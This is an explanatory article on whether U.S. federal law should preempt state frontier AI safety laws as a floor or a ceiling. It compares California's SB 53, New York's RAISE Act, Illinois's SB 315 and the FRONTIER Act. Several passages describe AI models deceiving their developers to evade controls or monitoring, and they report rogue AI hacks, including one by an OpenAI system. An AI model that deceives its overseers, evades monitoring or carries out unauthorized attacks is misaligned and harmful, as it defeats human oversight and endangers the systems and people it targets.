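# Federal preemption of state AI safety laws: floor or ceiling

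## What do preemption, a federal floor and a federal ceiling mean?

Federal preemption means that U.S. federal law overrides state law. Both levels of government may legislate on most matters of health, safety and commerce, and preemption determines which law a company or citizen must obey when both have done so. Several states now regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, and Congress is deciding whether a national law should replace the state rules (a federal ceiling) or set a minimum that states may exceed (a federal floor).

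The state laws in question cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models above a legal size threshold, usually 10^26 computing operations in training. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. Legislators treat these few companies separately from the many more businesses that use AI because they pose different dangers. A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants can harm those applicants, and lending law can deal with that. The frontier laws address the dangers that a model helps someone build a weapon, that thieves copy its weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model), or that its developer loses control of it. These dangers can be present before the model has any customers, and the developer is best placed to test for them, guard the weights or hold the model back, while a business that uses the model, such as the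 bank, can do very little about them.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. Most of the litigation is about whether the two conflict at all. According to *Federal Preemption* (2023), the Congressional Research Service's legal primer for Congress, the Supreme Court's preemption cases depend on what Congress intended and follow three routes.

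Express preemption is the plainest kind: Congress says in the statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court held that states could not enforce their own guidelines on fare advertising. Field preemption applies without such a clause when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. The Court relied on this ground in 1941 when it refused to let Pennsylvania run its own registration of foreigners alongside the federal one. A state law in such a field is preempted even if it agrees with federal law. Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with a particular federal rule. In the Court's example, no seller could obey both a federal law against selling avocados with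 more than 7% oil and a state law against selling avocados with less than 8%.

Conflict preemption also has a looser form, obstacle preemption, which applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued under state law that her car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had let carmakers choose among several restraints, so Honda could have fitted one without breaking any federal rule. The Court rejected the claim because the regulators had wanted a "variety and mix" of devices on the road. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a similar claim about rear seatbelts because it concluded that the choice of belt was not a significant federal objective. A federal rule can therefore work as a ceiling even if Congress never wrote one, and whether it does has to be settled in court.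 Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would abandon this doctrine, but they have not yet won a majority.

When Congress writes a preemption clause, its wording determines how much state law it displaces. A clause that preempts state laws "related to" a subject displaces the most. A railroad statute displaces much less because it preempts state rules only once a federal regulation is "covering the subject matter." The Court held that federal speed limits barred state claims about a train's speed but not claims about inadequate warning devices at the crossing. The federal meat inspection law bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. That wording preempted California slaughterhouse rules even though companies could have followed both sets of rules. State requirements that match the federal ones in substance have usually survived under the same phrase.

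Under the presumption against preemption, a rule of interpretation dating from 1947, courts are to assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone in some cases and not mentioned it in others, and the Congressional Research Service gives a long list of examples. In 2016 the Court also suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since stopped applying it in such cases, but one still applies it in areas that states have historically regulated. The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, devoted a section of its brief supporting the pesticide maker Monsanto to the courts' confusion about the presumption.

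Two 2026 decisions give a better idea of how the present Supreme Court rules on preemption. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2026), Justice Thomas wrote for a 6–3 majority that let a negligence suit proceed against a military contractor in a combat zone. The lower court had inferred preemption from an exception in the statute that governs suits against the federal government. After the ruling, a commentator on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, thought Monsanto might have trouble finding five votes in its own pending case (*Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion*, 2026). Monsanto won seven votes in that case, *Monsanto v. Durnell*. The law firm Dechert (2026) reports that the Court held that federal pesticide law blocks state claims that would force the company to add a cancer warning to a label the Environmental Protection Agency had approved without one.

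Justices Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Barrett were in both majorities, probably because the statutory text differed. The pesticide statute has a clause, titled "Uniformity", that bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The contractor had no comparable clause to cite. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a company will do much better if it can cite an express preemption clause than if it has to argue that Congress intended preemption without saying so.

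### Four kinds of provision

A floor is a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. A ceiling is a federal rule that states may neither weaken nor exceed. A moratorium bans state rules and puts no federal rule in their place. A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force and can accompany any of the other three.

Suppose state A gives frontier developers 3 days to report certain incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the government. State B gives them 15 days, and state C has no rule. (Real state deadlines also differ.) Congress then passes a law, and if the law sets a deadline, it is 10 days.

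| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 3 days | 15 days | no deadline |
| Federal floor of 10 days | 3 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Federal ceiling of 10 days | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Moratorium | no deadline | no deadline | no deadline |

In states B and C, the floor and the ceiling have the same effect, a stricter rule than the state had before. A ceiling therefore does not necessarily deregulate. It relaxes the law only where a state had gone further than Congress, as state A had, and if Congress had chosen 2 days, it would not have relaxed the law in any state. Of the three options, only the moratorium leaves every state with either less regulation than it had or, if it had none, still none.

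State A's deadline may also affect when companies report to other states. The theft of a model's weights is a single event that concerns every state where the company does business. A developer that must report to state A within 3 days will have investigated the theft and drafted its account by then, so it may well adopt 3 days for all its reports. A national company can therefore end up with a single deadline under a floor too, but one chosen by state A's legislature instead of Congress. Supporters of a ceiling see this as one state governing the other forty-nine. Supporters of a floor can answer that the company chose the shorter deadline for its own convenience, and that no law outside state A required it to.

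Deadlines are easy to compare because a 3-day deadline is stricter than a 10-day one. Other duties are harder to compare. If state A requires a report within 3 days but only for thefts, and the federal rule allows 10 days but also covers near misses, neither rule is stricter overall, and someone has to decide which parts of state A's law still apply. Congress has sometimes left that decision to an agency. Under the federal law on real estate settlements, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decides whether a state law is inconsistent with the federal one, but it may not find a state law inconsistent if that law gives consumers greater protection.

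The moratorium is worded as an order to the states, but the Constitution lets Congress regulate individuals, not states. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court treats a preemption clause as valid if it is best read as giving rights to private parties or restricting them. The airline statute seems to command the states ("no State . . . shall enact or enforce any law"), but the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. By the same reasoning, to be valid, a moratorium on AI rules would have to amount to a right of developers to operate free of state requirements. The airline law is the closest of these precedents to a moratorium, because Congress passed it to leave fares and routes to the market and wanted no state to regulate them again.

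Legislators usually write a floor with a savings clause. The federal statute on electronic payments preempts only state laws that are inconsistent with it, and provides that a state law is not inconsistent if it protects consumers better. Courts have generally enforced such plain language as written. Other savings clauses preserve only the right to sue, or provide that a company that has complied with federal law may still be liable under state law. These are less reliable. The car safety statute in *Geier* had a clause about compliance and liability. Because of that clause, the Court declined to read the statute's express preemption clause as barring the driver's claim, but it then held that the claim failed anyway as an obstacle to federal purposes. A sentence preserving state law may therefore not be enough to secure a floor, and the statute should also make clear that stricter state rules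 do not frustrate its purpose.

### Whether floors and ceilings differ in kind

A federal floor guards against too little regulation and a ceiling against too much, but the law professor William Buzbee (2007) argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that they also differ in how much they leave others to decide. A floor sets a minimum and leaves state legislatures, state regulators and courts free to add to it. A ceiling, which he preferred to call a "unitary federal choice", takes that freedom away from all of them, so the outcome depends on one institution having made the right decision at one time. Buzbee argued against relying on this because regulators go wrong in familiar ways: they act on poor or outdated information, know less than the companies they regulate, come under those companies' influence, and are slow to revisit their decisions.

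In the deadline example, suppose Congress picks 10 days, and experience shows that thieves put stolen weights to use within a week. Under the floor, any state can shorten its deadline at its next legislative session, and companies may then apply the shorter deadline everywhere. Under the ceiling, every state must wait for Congress, which could take a long time. Buzbee's *State Greenhouse Gas Regulation, Federal Climate Change Legislation, and the Preemption Sword* (2009) raises the concern that a national limit on emissions might be too lax from the start, or might become so as the science developed. It points out that businesses, regulators and interest groups all invest in whatever arrangement exists, so they resist changing it even when it has stopped working.

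However, a floor lets states correct a federal error in only one direction. If 10 days is too short and developers file hasty, useless reports, no state can lengthen the deadline under either a floor or a ceiling, and state A's 3-day deadline will make the problem worse. A floor protects against a federal rule that is too weak. The value of that protection depends on whether weak rules are a more likely or more harmful mistake than overly strict ones, and people who disagree about floors and ceilings are often disagreeing about that.

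Buzbee thought ceilings are sometimes justified. In the 2009 article, he found complete preemption most defensible for the design of mass-produced products sold everywhere, such as cars and appliances, and least suitable for rules about conduct and production processes, which vary from place to place. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. A developer offers one model nationwide, much as a carmaker sells the same car nationwide, but a duty to report incidents regulates the company's conduct, not the model's design.

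The standard objection to a floor is that it keeps the uncertainty and duplication that companies want a national law to end. Under a federal floor of 10 days, State C could still choose 2 days next year, and a fourth state could ask for the same facts on a different form, sent to a different office. The lawyer Alan Untereiner, one of the defenders of preemption quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued that without it national businesses are virtually certain to face complicated, overlapping and sometimes conflicting rules, some of them from officials with a narrower view and less expertise than a federal regulator. Buzbee acknowledged the point about certainty, as do other advocates of floors. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* says the loss of uniformity is real but "well worth the gain in protection".

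The burden depends on whether a company can meet the duties together. A company that reports in 3 days has also met a 10-day deadline, though it has to work faster and do some extra paperwork. Pesticide labels are harder because one label cannot both carry a cancer warning and omit it, and a manufacturer that uses different labels in different states has to keep its stock separate. The majority in *Durnell* gave weight to this, observing that being able to sell a product with a single label can be important to an efficient national market.

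The same decision also addresses Buzbee's fear of a frozen rule. Durnell had objected that an approved label may lag behind new evidence of danger. According to Dechert, the Court replied that the federal scheme can respond to such evidence: the agency continues to monitor safety, manufacturers must disclose what they learn, outsiders can petition for a review, and courts can review the agency's decisions. A federal ceiling can therefore adapt if the agency behind it does its job well. It can't adapt where Congress writes the number of days into the statute and gives no one the power to change it.

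## What do the state laws on frontier AI require, and how far do they differ?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect a year later. New York and Illinois copied much of their wording from California's law.

### How California's text spread

California's SB 53 was a second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a working group, which published its recommendations in June 2025, and Wiener put them into SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill "much narrower" than SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*,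 reported that technology companies lobbied to weaken it and that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal framework.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".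 She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They dropped the act's original threshold, which limited it to models whose training used more than $100 million of computing. New York's legislators even copied California's reasons for acting. California had found that not all developers were providing "reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and New York changed only the word "reporting" to "information" in that sentence.

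Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), followed California's law even more closely. It took that law's title and its plan for a public computing cluster, which California calls CalCompute and the Illinois bill called ILCompute.

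### What a developer must do

All three laws put their heavier duties on large frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They also define catastrophic risk in the same words. The harm from a single incident must reach the threshold of deaths, injuries or property damage, and a model must contribute to it by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

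The central duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the same ten topics in all three states. They include the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, how it protects unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses.

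None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can comply by setting a lax threshold and keeping to it, but can be fined for missing a strict one, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't prevent a company from making only modest commitments.

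The table follows the statutes as reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
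| Models covered | over 10^26 operations | same | same |
| Safety framework (large developers) | publish and follow | same, but "in detail" | same as California |
| Critical safety incident | report within 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | report within 24 hours | same | same |
| Risks from internal use (large developers) | summary to the state, normally every 3 months | same | same |
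| Independent audit (large developers) | none | none | yearly |
| Company filing and fee (large developers) | none | every 2 years, plus a share of the state's costs | yearly, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | safety staff | none in the act | safety staff, with a wider protection in general law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | same as New York |
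| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The three states' laws require developers to report only four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service and not have to report the theft to any of the three states, as long as nobody was hurt.

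California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this limit to late amendments. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois protects the same group, and also amended its general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against any employee who in good faith reports a violation of its AI act.

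Large developers in California and Illinois must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report concerns anonymously. They must send the person who raised a concern a monthly update and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive that report.

### Is it a patchwork?

Commentators disagree about whether these laws add up to a patchwork. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. A few months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that New York was doing the opposite, because RAISE harmonizes with California's rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies one core template in all three states. John Bailey's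 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise groups the laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Part of the disagreement is about which laws to count. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted 726 AI bills pending or awaiting a governor's signature in March 2026. Its examples include a Minnesota bill on using consumer data to set prices and a Hawaii bill on algorithmic discrimination. Those bills would bind retailers and employers, and would place very few duties on a company for training a frontier model. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* opposes most of these measures, but it describes several distinct patchworks rather than one. A large total is therefore weak evidence that frontier developers face conflicting rules. The test for those developers is how much work they must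 repeat to comply with different states' laws.

Developers can do most of the compliance work once for all three states. Each state requires a developer to publish a framework on its own website, covering the same ten topics. The wording differs only in that New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A framework detailed enough for California might not be detailed enough for New York, but one written for New York should satisfy the others. The transparency report is also the same in all three states, except that Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

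Incident reporting rules differ more, but a developer can still use the same report in all three states. Each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California allows 15 days from the discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline can run from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that files within 72 hours of that point will meet all three deadlines. It must still send the report to four offices, because Illinois requires copies for both its emergency agency and its Attorney General.

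The laws also differ on what counts as deploying a model, which triggers the duty to publish a transparency report. All three states exempt giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and Illinois also exempts access mainly for research. A developer that lends an unreleased model to a university laboratory for research may therefore owe a report in California and New York but not in Illinois, though it could comply with all three laws by publishing one anyway. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that such differences in definition and scope may look small but have often held up legislation.

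New York and Illinois do impose some additional duties. They require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and their contacts for regulators, and to pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and update it sooner if the facts change. This paperwork can't be much of a burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

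The Illinois audit is a larger commitment. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework and disclosure rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

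This kind of audit tests whether a company kept its promises, but doesn't assess whether those promises were good enough to make the model safe. The developer also chooses the auditor. Even so, the audit fills a gap in the other two laws. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Since a developer will probably publish one framework for the whole country, the Illinois auditor will in effect also be checking the framework that California requires, and California officials can read the published findings for free.

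Unlike the two avocado rules, any two of these duties can be met together, because no state forbids what another requires. In each case the developer can follow the stricter rule or file an extra document.

The better case for calling these laws a patchwork rests on how they are enforced and how they may change. If a large developer breaks its own framework, three attorneys general can each sue over the same lapse, and they may interpret the framework differently. Together they could recover at most $3 million for a first violation. For a later one the maximum is $7 million, because California's limit stays at $1 million while the other two rise to $3 million each. That $7 million is 1.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. New York's new office may also write regulations and consider further reporting requirements.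 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The other states don't have to follow, so the laws could diverge.

### When a federal rule counts as compliance

Each of the three laws lets a developer meet some of its state duties by following a federal rule. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting, so the framework and all other duties still apply. The state office that receives the reports may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the document is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead.

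Illinois goes further than California and New York by providing that compliance with a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole act. But it also demands more of the rule, which must also address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act and require independent audits at least roughly as strict. Illinois's emergency management agency designates the rule in consultation with the Attorney General. California's and New York's offices "may" designate a federal rule, while the Illinois agency "shall" designate one or more, though it can do so only once a qualifying rule exists.

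Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 10 days, as in the earlier example, and left state law in place. California could accept the federal report, since 10 days is stricter than its 15-day deadline. New York and Illinois probably could not, because their deadline is 72 hours. If Congress chose 48 hours but required no audits, California and New York could both accept the federal rule, but Illinois still could not because it requires audits.

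A state official always decides whether the federal rule is strict enough, and in California and New York the official must withdraw the designation if the rule later falls short. The clauses therefore work much like a federal floor, but they spare companies duplicate work where the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress could still displace the state laws outright, and SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

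If a developer chooses the federal route and breaks the federal rule, it also violates state law, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty. A federal guidance document that is not otherwise binding could therefore become enforceable against a developer that chose to follow it. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time, while California and Illinois will accept a federal rule under which incident reports go only to the federal government.

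As introduced in February 2026, a different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met that condition by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

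### What the first year in California has shown

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its effect on companies is hard to measure. Its clearest requirement is that developers publish a framework, but the legislature found when it passed the law that the major developers were already doing so voluntarily, so published frameworks are little evidence of its effect. Under SB 53, a developer can now be fined for ignoring its own framework or for deleting a commitment without telling anyone.

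States will be slow to publish official figures on incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary of incident reports by January 1, 2027, with the details anonymized, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's Attorney General must report annually on what whistleblowers have submitted but has no duty to report on enforcement.

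Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 did not cover a hack by an OpenAI system, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Under the law's definition, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage is not a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its own developer in the way the law describes. Yet a reporting system ought to collect reports of such break-ins, because they show what a model can do before anyone is hurt.

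OpenAI did disclose such events to the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute cautions that the European reporting duty has important limits too. In August 2026, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

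Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementation. They argue that AI changes so fast that governments risk either locking in bad rules or acting too late, and that SB 53 responds by making companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. They consider the law a first step and say California still needs to get enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports. One author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the reports. Their argument depends on the state receiving the evidence, so an incident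 definition that lets serious break-ins go unreported weakens it.

In September 2026, before the first annual summary and amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight. If those standards become binding, California, which wrote the common text, will be the first state to move well beyond it.

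Legislators in other states have also proposed frontier rules. In Michigan, Republican State Representative Sarah Lightner introduced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act in 2025. In New Jersey, S 1802, a bill pending in March 2026, would require companies to run safety tests on their AI and report the results to the state. Tests could be harder to reuse across states than documents, because a developer can post one framework publicly but would have to run two tests if two states prescribed different ones for the same danger.

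## What would the bills before Congress do to state AI safety laws?

Congress has passed no law that displaces SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Its first proposal, in 2025, was a moratorium on state AI laws in general. The main bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would instead replace state rules on three subjects with federal ones. In November 2026, one of the bill's two authors proposed allowing stricter state rules to remain in force.

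### From a moratorium to a floor

In 2025, Republicans tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a second attempt. According to the New Jersey Globe, a similar policy came up in negotiations over the annual defense bill, and Congress dropped it both times after bipartisan opposition. President Trump then signed an executive order targeting state AI laws in December.

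On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". This went further than the moratorium in that a national standard would include some federal rule. The framework was a set of recommendations, so Congress still had to write the rule.

Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate, especially among Trump administration officials, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks in April. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft's main duties would fall on frontier developers with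 more than $500 million in gross revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists provisions on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification organizations, licensed outside bodies that assess whether a developer's safety measures are adequate.

In exchange, the draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Readers disagreed about what that phrase covered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concluded that it could preempt all three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override a group of state laws that included Illinois's SB 315. Either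 reading is possible. SB 315 requires developers to publish documents and submit to audits, which could count as regulating disclosure rather than development, but it also requires them to follow their own safety frameworks while building and using models. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would preempt so much.

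Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no expiry date.

By September, dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and news of a Senate draft emerged that month. On November 19, two groups of House members separately proposed a federal floor. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve more protective state laws. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling".

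| Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | bars state AI laws for ten years | none | removed by the Senate |
| White House framework (March 2026) | one national standard | to be "minimally burdensome" | recommendations |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | bars state laws on AI development for three years | duties for frontier developers | discussion draft; led to the FRONTIER Act |
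| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | ceiling on three subjects, no expiry | duties for frontier developers | introduced and sent to two House committees |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | floor | duties for frontier developers | summary published, no bill text |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | floor | duties for frontier developers | outline published, no bill text |

### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers

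H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the only 2026 proposal in the table that has been introduced as a bill. Section 9 defines three "covered subject areas" and forbids states to regulate AI developers within them.

The first area, risk transparency, covers anything a developer must disclose, to a state or anyone else, about how it manages catastrophic risks, how it tests for them and what the tests found. It also covers disclosures about a model's capabilities or training that relate to those risks. The safety frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries that the three states require all fall in this area.

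The next category is auditing and independent verification, which covers any outside assessment of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, including the yearly audit in Illinois. It also covers any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model, so a state could not require a license to train a frontier model. The word "registration" may also cover the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require from large developers.

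The last area is incident reporting, which covers reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model and about other events that are relevant to a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm.

Within these areas, no state or local government may adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers". A developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys it.

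Four exceptions follow. States keep their generally applicable laws, as long as these do not target AI developers. If a company published a safety framework under the federal act and lied in it, a state could probably still sue under its ordinary law against deceiving consumers. States may also regulate businesses and individuals that use AI, such as a bank that uses it to score loan applicants, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers about how a model is developed, trained, evaluated or released. They may protect minors from harms caused by AI systems, for example with rules on age verification or content that promotes self-harm.

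The remaining exception lets states decide how their own governments buy and use AI. California could use it to pressure developers into independent audits, by refusing to buy models from any developer that had not passed one. Such a purchasing rule would be weaker than a law, because a developer could avoid the audit by not selling to the state.

### Would the laws already in force survive?

The bill does not define "new". If the word refers to time, the clause would freeze state law as it stood on the day of enactment. SB 53 would stay in force, but California could not add to it, even to correct its narrow definition of an incident. Illinois would be a harder case because its audit requirement became law in July 2026 but does not bind anyone until January 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a developer could argue that the audit was a new obligation.

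"New" could also mean additional to what federal law requires. A state could then keep a duty that the federal act also imposes, as state requirements that match federal ones have usually survived under the meat inspection law. But that law uses the words "in addition to, or different than", and the drafters of section 9 could have used them too if they had wanted the same result.

The sponsors intended a broader reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill says the clause is "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. The words "adopt or enforce" give this reading some support, because a ban on enforcement matters most for laws that already exist. But a court that accepted it would have to treat "new" as having no effect, and courts usually try to give every word of a statute some meaning.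 They also give the text priority over a sponsor's explanation, and this one repeats "new" without defining it.

An obligation that has bound a company since January 2026 isn't new in the ordinary sense of the word, so the clause may fail to displace the laws it was written for. Congress could fix this by deleting "new" or by naming the statutes it wants to displace. Otherwise, developers would have to keep complying with the state laws or risk penalties while the courts decided.

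If the sponsors' reading prevailed, California would probably have to stop enforcing its rules on frameworks and incidents before some of the federal duties began. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor under the federal act until a year later, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. In the meantime, federal law would replace only a small part of California's rules, by requiring developers to publish a transparency report with each new model and to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about any critical safety incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin.

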